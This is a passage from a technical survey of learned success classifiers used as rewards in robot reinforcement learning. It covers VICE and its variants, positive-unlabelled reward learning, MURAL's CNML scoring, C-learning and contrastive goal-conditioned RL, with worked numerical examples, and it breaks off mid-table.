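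VICE therefore rewards success itself only in a limited sense. It works as intended if the examples show the different endings in roughly the same proportions as a good policy would produce, or if the classifier can't distinguish them. If a user photographs the mug 70 times with the handle to the left and 10 times with it to the right, and the policy visits both endings equally, the left-hand ending gets a bonus of log 7, or about 1.9, over the right-hand one, even though the task gives no reason to prefer it.

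The trained classifier is also not a reliable success detector. If the policy comes to match the examples, the classifier's ideal output is 0.5 everywhere and the log-odds reward is 0. Fu, Luo and Levine show that f then equals the logarithm of the optimal policy's action probabilities. f therefore describes what the policy does in each state, and they found that such a reward can fail when the environment changes.

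### Saturation far from the goal

The opposite problem occurs at the start of training. The mug is nowhere near the coaster, so the policy's states and the success examples don't overlap, and the discriminator can separate them perfectly. Its output then saturates close to 0 for everything the policy does, so the reward doesn't distinguish a push in the right direction from a push in the wrong one.

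A frozen classifier with a sharp boundary has the same flat regions, but retraining makes them more likely because each round can separate the two sets more completely. The boundary may also lie anywhere in the gap between the sets. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a two-dimensional maze in which the agent starts in one corner and the success examples lie in the opposite one. A classifier trained to convergence gave no useful reward along the way. Weakening it, by stopping training early or penalising large weights, produced a smoother reward that misled the agent in other places.

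Li and colleagues also ran VICE on mazes and simulated robot tasks. In one maze, it learned to reward straight-line closeness to the successful states, and the agent got stuck behind a wall. This seems to contradict the 2018 results, in which VICE guided the agent as well as a hand-written reward did. The difference is probably due to the layout of the tasks. On open ground, states that look more like success are usually closer to it, so a smooth network happens to give rewards that increase toward the goal. In a winding maze, the agent first has to move away from the goal, and a reward based on similarity discourages this.

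The discriminator can also saturate because of irrelevant details. Zhang and colleagues describe this for humanoid robots that imitate recorded human motion. Fitting the recordings to the robot's body can leave feet that slide or sink into the ground, which the physical robot cannot do. The discriminator can recognise the recordings by these flaws, and then no improvement in the robot's movement raises its score. The same could happen with success photographs. If they were taken in the morning and the robot practises under lamps, the discriminator can tell the two sets apart by lighting alone, and then even a mug placed perfectly on the coaster scores near 0.

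Several remedies deliberately make the discriminator's task harder. Singh and colleagues used mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels. A blend of 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7, so the network learns to change its output gradually. Zhang and colleagues penalise steep changes in the discriminator's output. They also replace the recorded motions with those of a second policy trained to follow the recordings in the same simulator, so both sets of states obey the same physics. In their simulations, this reduced the early saturation.

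Even without full saturation, the reward can be unsteady. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method with a similar discriminator, as a simulated humanoid learned to walk. The researchers stopped updating the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training only the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy still varied widely, though less so after longer training. They also point out that each policy update can lead into states outside both training sets, where the discriminator's output is arbitrary.

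One proposed alternative is a reward learned beforehand from the examples alone, so it never depends on the policy. On six single-skill imitation tasks, AMP's final poses were closer to the recordings on four, the two methods tied on walking, and the fixed reward was slightly ahead on running. The fixed reward therefore did not clearly outperform AMP, though it should have if a changing reward were the main obstacle.

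## Human labels, unlabelled data and uncertainty in the classifier

VICE works poorly when the user has few success examples, when many of the policy's own successes accumulate among the negatives, or when the classifier separates positives from negatives so well that the reward becomes flat. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups each changed a different part of the method. Singh and colleagues added a step in which a person answers labelling questions. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, changed the training loss. Li and colleagues, in MURAL, changed how the classifier computes its score.

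### Asking about the highest-scoring image

According to Singh and colleagues, VICE alone needs thousands of success examples before training starts. On the real robot, they supplied only 80 per task and collected more labels during practice. They call the combined method VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries). From time to time, the program picks the visited state with the highest classifier score, shows its image to the user and asks whether it is a success. If the user says yes, the program adds the image to the success examples.

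Active learning usually requests a label for the example the classifier is least sure of, with a score near 0.5. That may be the best way to improve average accuracy, but it does little to stop the policy from exploiting the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier gives 0.5 to an image in which the gripper hides the mug and 0.99 to an odd arm pose. The policy will head for the odd pose, and labelling the image of the hidden mug won't stop it.

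If human queries are the only thing added to an ordinary classifier, a "no" gives it a negative example where the policy was about to exploit an error. In VICE-RAQ, a "no" adds nothing, because VICE already labels every visited state a failure. Only a "yes" adds information, and asking about high-scoring states makes a "yes" more likely.

These answers also soften the penalty that VICE puts on success. In the earlier mug example, a policy that spent 40% of its time in the left-handed ending got a score of 0.20 there, because only a tenth of the examples showed that ending. With 80 examples, eight show it. If the user then says yes to 20 more images of it, the ending makes up 28 of 100 examples, and the score rises to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.40) = 0.41 because the examples are now closer to how this policy finishes.

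The off-policy version of VICE, as mentioned above, draws the actions missing from the success photographs from the current policy and takes its negatives from the replay buffer. If the actions of the negatives came from the same policy, the ratio that the discriminator learns would be

p₊(s)π(a|s) / (p₋(s)π(a|s)) = p₊(s)/p₋(s),

and the invented action would have no effect. Actions stored in the replay buffer come from older policies, so with those the cancellation is only approximate.

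Taking the negatives from the buffer instead of the current policy raises the left-handed ending's score from 0.20 to 0.50 if that ending takes up 40% of the policy's time but only 10% of the buffer. But a newly found false positive also loses its score more slowly. If the arm spent half of its last 500 steps in an odd pose, that pose is still only 5% of a 5,000-step buffer.

Stored rewards also go out of date as the classifier changes. *REBOOT* (2023), which reuses data from earlier tasks to train a real robot hand, recomputes rewards for data on the current object. For data on other objects, it keeps the rewards from the classifiers trained for those earlier tasks, because the current classifier would give nearly all of that data a negligible reward.

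The real-robot comparison used 25 to 75 queries, depending on the task, and ten test trials per task.

| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE alone | Queries alone | VICE-RAQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing the mug | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping the cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Placing the book | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

With ten trials, the difference between 60% and 100% is weak evidence. If two equally good policies failed four times between them, one policy would have all four failures about 9% of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 0% results. VICE alone failed at pushing and queries alone failed at the bookshelf, so neither can replace the other. A likely reason is that 75 answers can remove at most 75 false positives, whereas VICE labels every visited state automatically but has only 80 examples of success to learn from.

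In the simulated tasks of Singh and colleagues, mixup, which blends training images, helped with opening a door and picking up an object but slightly hurt pushing. Later image-based systems rely on it more. *REBOOT* found mixup and a penalty on steep changes in the classifier's output essential for keeping VICE stable. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) adds random crops and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can amplify small differences.

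VICE-RAQ assumes that the states the policy reaches are the most worth labelling. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested a related assumption with a large pretrained model that predicts task progress from video. They fine-tuned a separate version on failures from each of four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, the starting policy's own attempts, videos of people, and simulation. They used each version, together with a human success label, to train a real robot on three tasks. Average success rose from 40% with the original model to between 60% and 73% with the fine-tuned versions.

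Failures staged by the operator gave the best average, even with five recordings per task instead of the ten used in the other versions, so the policy's own failures were not clearly the most useful. Over 60 trials, though, 60% and 73% differ by only eight successes, which could be due to chance. The policy's failures were also recorded before training, so they did not include the states a policy discovers by exploiting the reward, which VICE-RAQ is designed to find. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues did see such a problem in the original model. On a cup-stacking task, it predicted about 50% progress before any cup had moved, and training on it lowered the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

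### Treating the policy's data as unlabelled

Xu and Denil start from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), whose discriminator separates expert demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, much as VICE separates success examples from visited states. They argue that the policy's data are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, not a set of negatives. Learning a classifier from positives and such a mixture is called positive-unlabelled (PU) learning.

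Let η be the fraction of successes in the mixture. Write E₊, E₋ and Eᵤ for averages over successes, failures and unlabelled data. With sorted data, the loss to minimise would be

η E₊[−log c] + (1 − η) E₋[−log(1 − c)].

The second term needs failures, which the user doesn't have. But an average over the mixture is η times the average over successes plus (1 − η) times the average over failures, and therefore

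(1 − η) E₋[−log(1 − c)] = Eᵤ[−log(1 − c)] − η E₊[−log(1 − c)].

Everything on the right can be computed. The classifier first pays for every high score in the policy's data, and then gets back the part that true successes should account for. A flexible network can abuse this refund by making the difference ever more negative, although the term it replaces can't fall below zero. Xu and Denil therefore use the corrected loss

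η E₊[−log c] + max(0, Eᵤ[−log(1 − c)] − η E₊[−log(1 − c)]),

and when the difference becomes negative, their training procedure pushes it back up.

Suppose half of the policy's states are successes, η is 0.5, and the classifier gives 0.99 to every success and 0.01 to every failure. Treated as a negative, each success in the policy's data has a loss of −log 0.01 = 4.6. Because successes make up half of the data, they add 2.3 to the average loss. The classifier can reduce this only by lowering the score of success or by finding an irrelevant detail, such as the lighting, that distinguishes the examples from the policy's successes. The correction subtracts 2.3, so the corrected loss is close to zero and the classifier can stay as it is. This holds even if the handle is to the left in every one of the policy's successes, because the correction uses only the total share of successes.

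The loss does not determine which of the policy's states are successes. Xu and Denil describe it as pushing the network to accept a certain proportion of the policy's data, and they rely on the network's tendency to score similar images alike to determine which data it accepts. The network could therefore reject an unfamiliar way of succeeding or accept a failure that looks like a success.

The other difficulty is that η, the share of successes among the policy's states, is unknown. If it is set to 0.5 when only 10% of those states are successes, the correction for successes in the unlabelled data is too large, and the network can accept another 40% of the data, all failures, without increasing its loss. If the true share is 90%, the correction is too small, and the network is still partly penalised for accepting successes. In Xu and Denil's simulated lifting task, a low η made the classifier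 reject everything, and a high one made it accept everything. They chose η by trial and error, ending with values from 0.25 to 0.7. They also acknowledge that η should rise as the policy improves, so a fixed value is likely to be too high early in training and too low later.

The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. The reward models received only images, while the policies received exact positions. With 50 demonstrations, every method learned to walk. On lifting, GAIL without image augmentation failed from the start. Even with heavy augmentation, it learned more slowly than the PU version, which came close to the expert. On stacking, with 200 demonstrations, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit at about 10 million steps. The PU version did much better but stayed below the best possible performance.

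Scores on held-out demonstrations support the explanation. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator came to reject these demonstrations while still accepting the ones it had trained on. The PU classifier accepted both. By the end, it also classified about half of the policy's data as successful, which Xu and Denil count in its favour. However, with η set to 0.5, the loss pushes the classifier towards that result whether or not half the data are successes.

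### Withholding reward from unfamiliar states

Xu and Denil use the same loss to counter classifier exploitation. They train a separate reward model on labelled states, and the PU classifier learns where that model's predictions can be trusted. The classifier's positives are those labelled states, and its unlabelled data are the states the policy visits. If the classifier scores a state at 0.5 or less, the reward for that state is set to zero.

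Without this filter, the policies found several ways to exploit the reward model. The walker held a walking pose without moving. The lifting arm dropped the banana and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, while the stacking arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. In each case, the filter removed the reward. Another defence, using the lowest prediction from several reward models, worked for a while on the walker but then failed because all the models were wrong in the same region. With the filter, the lifting arm performed about as well as with the true reward. Its performance stayed near that level even when the researchers changed the shape of the surrounding blocks between collecting the labels and training the policy.

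The filter needs labelled rewards, which Xu and Denil took from the simulator, so the user has to supply more than a set of success examples. It may also suppress a new and better way of doing the task if that is too far from the labelled states.

### Later uses of unlabelled data

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the PU loss to stored robot data and sets η to 0.5 throughout. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) trains a classifier to predict whether a goal can be reached from a given state. Its positive examples pair states with goals the robot reached later in the same recording, and its unlabelled examples pair states with random goals. Using a fixed dataset removes one of the difficulties above, since the share of reachable pairs doesn't change as the policy improves. The classifier's scores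 determine which pairs are used more often in training. On one simulated task, turning a block with a robot hand, performance improved by nearly 50%.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines human labels with this approach to missing labels on real robots. An operator presses a button to confirm a success. The confirmed images become positives, and all other images become "weak negatives". The classifier's own predictions never become positive labels, so the classifier can't reinforce its own confident mistakes.

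They don't apply the PU correction, but they use PU theory to describe the resulting bias. The probability that an image is confirmed is the probability that it shows success multiplied by the probability that the operator confirms a success of that kind. If operators confirm 90% of successes in one scene and 50% in another, an image with a 60% chance of showing success in the first scene has a confirmation probability of 0.54, while a certain success in the second has a probability of 0.50. The classifier can therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

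They accept this bias because a false positive is more harmful in their system, since it ends the attempt and stores a wrong reward. The classifier's output must exceed 0.95 on two consecutive frames before it gives a reward, and an updated version replaces the old one only gradually.

When the researchers changed the scene during training, the frozen classifier's agreement with the operator fell to about 46% on a pushing task and 40% on putting away a medicine box, where guessing would give 50%. Updating the classifier raised agreement to about 96% and 91%. These figures count any unconfirmed success that the classifier accepts as an error, so they don't measure true accuracy. Success rates are better evidence. Under strongly altered lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of pushing trials and 73% of medicine-box trials, compared with 70% and 47% without the classifier updates. Each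 success rate comes from one selected policy, so another training run could give a different gap.

### Scoring a state under both labels

Li and colleagues address the flat reward far from the goal, which also affects states that the policy has never tried. MURAL replaces the ordinary classifier's prediction rule with conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML), which works as follows for a state s:

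1. Add s to the training data with the label "success", fit the classifier, and note the probability it gives to success at s.
2. Add s with the label "not success" instead, fit the classifier again, and note the probability it gives to failure at s.
3. Divide the first probability by the sum of the two. The result is the reward.

If the data contain many failures similar to s, the classifier can't easily fit a success label to s, so the first probability is low. If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label equally well, and the reward is close to ½.

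The calculation is exact if the classifier is a lookup table with a separate entry for each state. Suppose s appears n times in the data, n₊ times as a success and n₋ times as a failure. After one more success, the best-fitting probability of success is (n₊ + 1)/(n + 1). After one more failure instead, the best-fitting probability of failure is (n₋ + 1)/(n + 1). The denominators cancel, which leaves

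(n₊ + 1)/(n₊ + 1 + n₋ + 1) = (n₊ + 1)/(n + 2).

| Visits to a state that is not in the examples | Ordinary classifier | CNML |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | undefined (0/0) | 1/2 |
| 8 | 0 | 1/10 |
| 98 | 0 | 1/100 |
| 998 | 0 | 1/1,000 |

The reward of a state therefore falls each time the policy visits it without success, so the policy gets more reward for trying something new. Other methods compute this kind of exploration bonus by counting visits. In a neural network, similar states share parameters, so an untried state near the success examples tends to score higher than one near many known failures.

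Li and colleagues found that fitting the classifier twice for every state took 15 to 21 seconds per state, or between four and six hours for each round of 1,000 steps. They speed this up with meta-learning, which trains a network's starting weights so that it adapts quickly to new problems. Each practice problem consists of the dataset plus one of its own points with a label of 0 or 1, and meta-learning adjusts the starting weights until a single training step gives a good fit. Scoring a new state then takes one step for each label, or about 0.009 seconds in total. A round takes 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 for an ordinary classifier.

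The single added point could easily have little effect on this process, because in a dataset of 2,048 points divided into batches of 32, only one batch in 64 would contain it. Li and colleagues therefore put it in every batch with a correspondingly smaller weight, and they give more weight to points that resemble it. One training step from ordinary starting parameters performed much worse than one from meta-learned parameters.

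MURAL was tested on seven simulated tasks with 150 success examples each: two mazes, three tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robot hand moving an object. It generally learned faster than VICE, with or without an added novelty bonus, and often reached higher success rates. It also matched or beat a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance. On the picking task, its reward increased as the ball's height approached the goal, even before the arm had ever lifted the ball that far.

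Li and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the effects of exploration and guidance. When they trained the CNML part without success examples and added its output to an ordinary classifier's reward, performance was poor, so counting visits alone does not explain the results. They also scrambled the coordinates of a maze so that neighbouring positions no longer had similar coordinates. MURAL still solved it in most runs, though less effectively than the original maze, while VICE did much worse. In the normal maze, MURAL visited about 70% of the positions, which is a lot of exploring to reach one goal.

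MURAL uses the same negatives as VICE, so it also penalises success. If the left-handed mug ending makes up 10% of 1,000 examples and 40% of 1,000 policy states, its reward in the lookup-table case is (100 + 1)/(500 + 2) = 0.20, while a pose that the arm has never tried gets 0.50. The policy would then earn more reward by leaving the coaster, at least until it had tried the alternatives. This is less likely in the published tasks, which had a single goal position or angle.

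*Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023) later used CNML to choose intermediate goals for practice rather than to provide the reward.

### Choosing between them

| Method | What the user supplies | Error it mainly removes | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VICE-RAQ | 80 success images and 25 to 75 answers | Exploited false positives, with few initial examples | Someone must be available, and wrong answers enter the data |
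| PU loss | Demonstrations and a value for η | Successes counted as failures | η is unknown and changes during training |
| MURAL | 150 success states | Flat reward in untried states | Success still loses reward as it becomes common |

MURAL gives unfamiliar states a reward of about ½ so that the policy will explore them, while Xu and Denil's filter gives them no reward because the reward model may be wrong there. Wasted visits do little harm in a simulated maze, but a real arm can't explore much. In the 6,200 steps of the mug experiment, it could visit at most 0.06% of ten million poses. On such an arm, MURAL would have to rely almost entirely on similarity between states, and Li and colleagues did not test it on a real robot or with camera images as the classifier's input.

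Many current real-robot systems, including those of Luo and colleagues and Johannsmeier and Narang, collect far more labels before training. An operator holding down a button can label images much faster than a person answering questions one at a time, so labelling takes little time if a person can show the robot the relevant failures in advance. Asking questions during training is more useful for failures that only the policy produces.

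## C-Learning: classifying which states lie in the future

The earlier classifiers score the robot's current state, and a separate reinforcement learning algorithm learns which actions lead to high scores later. C-learning does both with one classifier. Given a state, an action and a second state, it outputs the probability that the second state comes from the future of the first rather than from a random moment in the robot's recordings. When the second state is the goal, this output shows which actions make the goal more likely, so it can serve as the Q-function.

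The user supplies a single goal state, such as one image of the mug on the coaster, and labels no failures. The robot's recordings provide all the training examples, because they show which states followed which.

### Why an exact-match reward is zero

The usual goal-conditioned reward, 1 when the current state equals the goal g and 0 otherwise, works on a grid. But the position of a mug on a table is a pair of real numbers, and if its movement is slightly random, the probability that it ever lands exactly on the goal's coordinates is zero. As *C-Learning* points out, every policy then has an expected return of 0, so the correct Q-function is 0 everywhere and doesn't distinguish a good push from a bad one.

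A designer can avoid this by rewarding every state within, say, 2 cm of the goal, but that requires a measure of distance, which camera images don't provide. A common alternative is **hindsight relabelling**, which replaces the goal of a recorded attempt with a state that the attempt actually reached. If the robot aimed for the coaster and pushed the mug 10 cm too far left, the recording becomes a successful example of pushing the mug to that spot. A policy that takes the goal as an input can learn from such examples before the mug has reached the coaster. Kaelbling's algorithm, which updated its estimates for all goals after each step, is an early form of this idea.

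Q-learning with relabelled goals often works, but *C-Learning* argues that it is unclear what the learned Q-values mean. They can't be expected returns, because those are all 0. They can't be probability densities either, because the Q-values lie between 0 and 1 if attempts end at the goal, while a density can exceed 1. For example, a density over positions from 0 to ½ has to average 2.

### The future-state distribution

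C-learning asks how densely the robot's future states cluster around the goal. The future-state distribution is

p₊(g | s, a) = (1 − γ)(p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …).

Here p₁ is the probability of being at g one step after taking action a in state s, p₂ is the probability after two steps, and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. (The definition printed in *C-Learning* has an extra factor of γ, so its weights add up to only γ. The version here agrees with the recursion that the method uses.)

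If a run stopped with probability 1 − γ after every step, p₊ would be the distribution of the state in which it stopped. At γ = 0.9, the next state gets 10% of the weight and the one after it 9%, and the run would stop after ten steps on average.

For continuous states, p₁, p₂ and p₊ are densities. A density can be positive at a point even though the probability of hitting that point exactly is zero, so p₊ still distinguishes a policy that often brings the mug near g from one that doesn't. Maximising p₊ favours reaching the goal soon and staying there, because every step at the goal adds to the sum.

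### Learning from recorded futures

Estimating a density over images directly would be hard, so C-learning estimates it with a classifier. The simplest version, Monte Carlo C-learning, builds its training examples as follows:

1. Pick a random state s and action a from the recordings.
2. Draw a number of steps at random, using the weights above, and take the state that many steps later in the same recording as a positive.
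3. Take a state from a random point in all the recordings as a negative.

An ideal classifier then outputs

C(s, a, g) = p₊(g | s, a) / (p₊(g | s, a) + p(g)),

where p(g) is the density of g among the random states. As before, the odds C/(1 − C) equal the density ratio, here p₊(g | s, a)/p(g).

Because p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest output also has the highest p₊, and the program can choose it without computing p(g). If a goal becomes more common among the negatives, the odds of all actions fall by the same factor and their order stays the same, which avoids VICE's penalty on success.

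Monte Carlo C-learning is an on-policy method because a recorded trajectory shows where an older policy went, perhaps while pursuing a different goal. The current policy might go somewhere else from the same state.

### The off-policy loss

The off-policy version needs only single steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. It relies on a recursion that splits the future into the next state and everything after it:

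p₊(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) + γ E[p₊(g | s′, a′)].

Here a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′ when pursuing g, and E averages over the possible next states and actions. The recording contains s′, so the program can sample from the first term directly. Sampling from the second would require running the current policy. Instead, C-learning takes a random state g from the recordings and weights it by how much likelier it is in the future of s′ than at a random moment. This weight equals the classifier's own odds at the next step:

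w = C(s′, a′, g) / (1 − C(s′, a′, g)).

Training maximises the average of

(1 − γ) log C(s, a, s′) + log(1 − C(s, a, g)) + γw log C(s, a, g).

The next state is a positive example, and the random state is both a negative example and a positive one with weight γw. If γ = 0.9 and w = 2, the random state's two labels together push the classifier's output for it towards 1.8/2.8 = 0.643. This is bootstrapping, because w comes from the classifier being trained, though the program treats w as a constant during each update. The program also trains the policy to choose actions with a high log C(s, a, g).

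Adding up the weights shows what the classifier learns. For given s, a and g, the positive examples have a total weight of (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) + γ p(g) E[w], and the negatives have a total weight of p(g). The best output has odds equal to the ratio of the two:

C/(1 − C) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a)/p(g) + γ E[w].

This is a Bellman equation, the kind of recursion that Q-learning also uses, with the odds in place of the Q-value. Apart from the factor 1 − γ, the implied reward is p(s′ = g | s, a)/p(g), which is how much more likely the goal is as the next state than as a randomly drawn state. The algorithm never computes this reward, so it needs neither a model of the environment's dynamics nor an estimate of p(g).

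For example, in a chain of three states, A always leads to B, B always leads to G, and the robot then stays in G forever. Let γ be 0.9, and let half of the random states be G, so that p(G) = 0.5.

| Starting state | p₊(G) | Odds | Output C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.643 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.667 |
| G | 1 | 2 | 0.667 |

From B, every future state is G. From A, the next state is B, with a weight of 0.1, and all later states are G, with a total weight of 0.9. The Bellman equation gives the same odds: 0.1 × 1/0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2 from B, and 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from A.

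The robot is certain to reach G from both A and B, so the output is not a probability of success. Like any classifier's output, it also depends on the negatives. If 90% of the random states were G, the outputs for A and B would be 0.500 and 0.526, so B would still score higher. The difference is small in either case. At γ = 0.99, one extra step lowers the odds by only 1%, so a slight error in the classifier can reverse the ranking of two actions.

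*C-Learning* proves that, when a table stores a separate value for every combination of inputs, these updates converge to the ideal classifier and the policy converges to the best goal-reaching policy. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks. In the robot experiments, the classifier made overconfident predictions and w became very large, so the researchers capped w at 2 for most tasks and at 50 for the others. They later found that the exact cap made little difference.

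### How well it predicts and controls

*C-Learning* compared predictions with the true future-state distribution on a grid of 25 squares, where that distribution is easy to calculate even though the agent's noisy observations of its position are continuous. When the data came from the policy under study, Q-learning with relabelling had more than three times the prediction error of C-learning. When the data came from a different policy, C-learning's error, measured as the KL divergence from the true distribution, was 14% lower than Q-learning's. Monte Carlo C-learning predicted poorly in that case, as would be expected from a method derived for on-policy data.

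The analysis also helps explain how to set λ, the fraction of random goals in hindsight relabelling, which users usually choose by trial and error. In one common form, Q-learning trains towards 1 when the new goal is the next state, and towards γ times the next Q-value when it is a random state. In the C-learning loss, the next state has weight 1 − γ and a random state has weight 1 + γw. Since w averages 1 over random states, their share of the total weight is (1 + γ)/2, which corresponds to λ = 0.95 at γ = 0.9. On the grid, Q-learning predicted best when λ was almost exactly (1 + γ)/2, for several choices of γ, and did worse than a uniform guess when λ was far off. Even with the best λ, it predicted less accurately than C-learning. In a simulated maze, a good choice of λ halved the final distance to the goal.

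The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as moving an arm to a given position and handling a pen with a robot hand. C-learning was competitive with the best relabelling methods on all eight. It ended substantially closer to the goal than those methods when a Sawyer arm had to move an object, such as a puck or a drawer. On these tasks, its policies learned to regrasp objects and make small corrections, behaviours that Popov and colleagues had needed a carefully shaped reward to obtain.

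These results required some tuning. For pushing and for the drawer, the researchers had to mix the off-policy loss with the Monte Carlo loss, because the weights w alone gave estimates that varied too much. C-learning has no λ to choose, but it was very sensitive to γ. The best value was 0.99 on most tasks, 0.7 for the pen and 0.3 for the hand. At γ = 0.3, the classifier predicts only 1.4 steps ahead on average, barely past the next state. The researchers also tuned γ for each task in the strongest competing method.

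### Every detail counts as part of the goal

C-learning treats the goal as one complete state from the distribution of states the robot visits. If the recordings contain no similar state, p₊ and p(g) are both zero in the data, and the output depends entirely on how the network generalises. A user could cause this by photographing the mug in different lighting or with the robot arm out of view.

Like any method that uses a single goal photograph, C-learning has no information about which details matter. It maximises the density of the whole image, including the direction of the handle. When the state is a list of named quantities, the user can pass only the relevant ones to the classifier, which then estimates the distribution of those alone. *C-Learning* did this for many of its tasks, using, for example, the arm's joint angles without their speeds and the pen's position without its orientation.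 Images don't allow this, but a varied set of success examples can serve the same purpose.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed that C-learning belongs to a larger family of methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to turn each input into a list of numbers, its representation, so that matching inputs get similar representations and mismatched ones do not. Here one network produces a representation φ(s, a) of a state and action, and another produces a representation ψ(g) of a possible future state. Each has 64 numbers. The critic, the part of the algorithm that scores actions, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

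f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g).

Training maximises

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))),

where g⁺ is a recorded future state, g⁻ is a random one, and σ converts any number into a probability. This is the Monte Carlo loss again, with σ(f) as the classifier. The ideal critic is therefore the logarithm of p₊(g | s, a)/p(g).

Representing state-action pairs and future states separately provides many negatives with little computation. From a batch of 256 state-action pairs and 256 future states, the program computes 512 representations and scores all 65,536 combinations. The 256 true pairs are positives and the rest are negatives.

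This version drops bootstrapping but still trains on old data from a replay buffer, so its critic reflects the average behaviour of many policies pursuing many goals. If the robot has to lift the mug to put it on a shelf, but in most recordings it was pursuing another goal and put the mug down again, the critic would undervalue lifting. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy improves, up to a small loss, if the program discards every recording whose actions would have had a noticeably different probability under the goal it actually reached. The permitted loss is 2γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the tolerated difference in probability. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.98, although the return in this setting can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative unless the filter is very strict. Filtering sometimes hurt performance in practice, and the main experiments left it out. *Self-Supervised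 On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) pairs the contrastive critic with an on-policy algorithm, which should reduce the mismatch between the critic and the current policy.

In simulation, the simple method did better than ordinary hindsight relabelling and imitation on most tasks. It was the only one of the four methods in that comparison that solved a task in which an arm moves an object from one bin to another. C-learning did better than the simple method on three tasks and worse on others, and a combination of the two losses was consistently among the best. Bootstrapping therefore seems to help on some tasks, though the simpler loss often works without it.

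The method also works on fixed datasets if the policy objective includes a term for imitating the recorded actions. It beat all the other methods on five of six benchmark mazes for a four-legged robot. In the two largest mazes, its success rates were 49% and 54%, compared with 40% and 48% for IQL, a strong bootstrapping method that doesn't relabel goals.

Learning from camera images was harder. On pushing and bin picking with a Sawyer arm, success stayed below 50%, although the other methods made no progress. Details irrelevant to the task can also make a policy fail. With another simulated arm, the trained policy pushed an object to its goal in 78% of trials. It still succeeded in 73% when the researchers changed the object from black to red, but in 0% when they changed the table from white to yellow. The table fills much of the image, and the training objective does not treat its colour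 as unimportant.

Many later methods use a different contrastive loss, InfoNCE. It presents the true future state among N − 1 random ones and trains the critic to pick it out:

log( exp f(s, a, g₁) / (exp f(s, a, g₁) + … + exp f(s, a, g_N)) ),

where g₁ is the true future state. This loss has a flaw when the critic also has to choose actions. If the network adds 5 to all the scores for one action, the fraction doesn't change, but the policy now prefers that action for no reason. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared logarithm of the denominator, which keeps such offsets small.

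### Exploring with a single goal

If a robot has never reached its goal, none of its recorded futures contain that goal. The usual remedy is to have the robot practise first on easier goals, which somebody has to choose. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) dropped the easier goals and had the robot pursue the one hard goal in every attempt. They otherwise left contrastive reinforcement learning unchanged. They expected this to fail, because the critic's scores for a goal it has never seen should be meaningless, and nothing in the method explicitly rewards exploration.

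They tested it on three simulated tasks with a Sawyer arm and on a spiral maze. A policy that moved at random never solved any of the arm tasks in 600,000 attempts at each.

| Task | Average number of attempts before the first success |
| --- | --- |
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Reaching the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Inserting a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

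The single goal also gave considerably higher success rates than a human-chosen mixture of easy, medium and hard goals. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rarely reached the goal even with a hand-written shaped reward. Before its first success, the robot learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. Once it reached the goal regularly, it explored less.

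Liu and colleagues have no theory that explains this, but they tested possible explanations with ablations. The robot pursues only one goal while collecting data, but the policy's training updates use many goals from the recordings. Restricting those updates to the hard goal lowered performance, so the method doesn't work by specialising the policy. Replacing the two representations with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together made the method ineffective. The exploration therefore seems to depend on how the representations generalise to a goal the robot hasn't yet reached. It can fail when the goal is impossible. In a maze, the agent moved towards such a goal, got stuck and left many other places unvisited.

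It would also be slow on a real arm. At about 125 steps per attempt and the pace of the mug experiment, the first success would take around four days of continuous practice for the lid and 20 days for the peg.

### Very deep networks

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, and adding more has often brought little benefit. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that contrastive reinforcement learning does benefit from more layers. They used InfoNCE and scored each pair by the negative distance between its two representations, so closer pairs score higher. (The printed formula omits the minus sign.) To keep deep networks trainable, they added shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block, and they rescaled the values inside each layer.

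The measure of success is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the simulated robot spends near the goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
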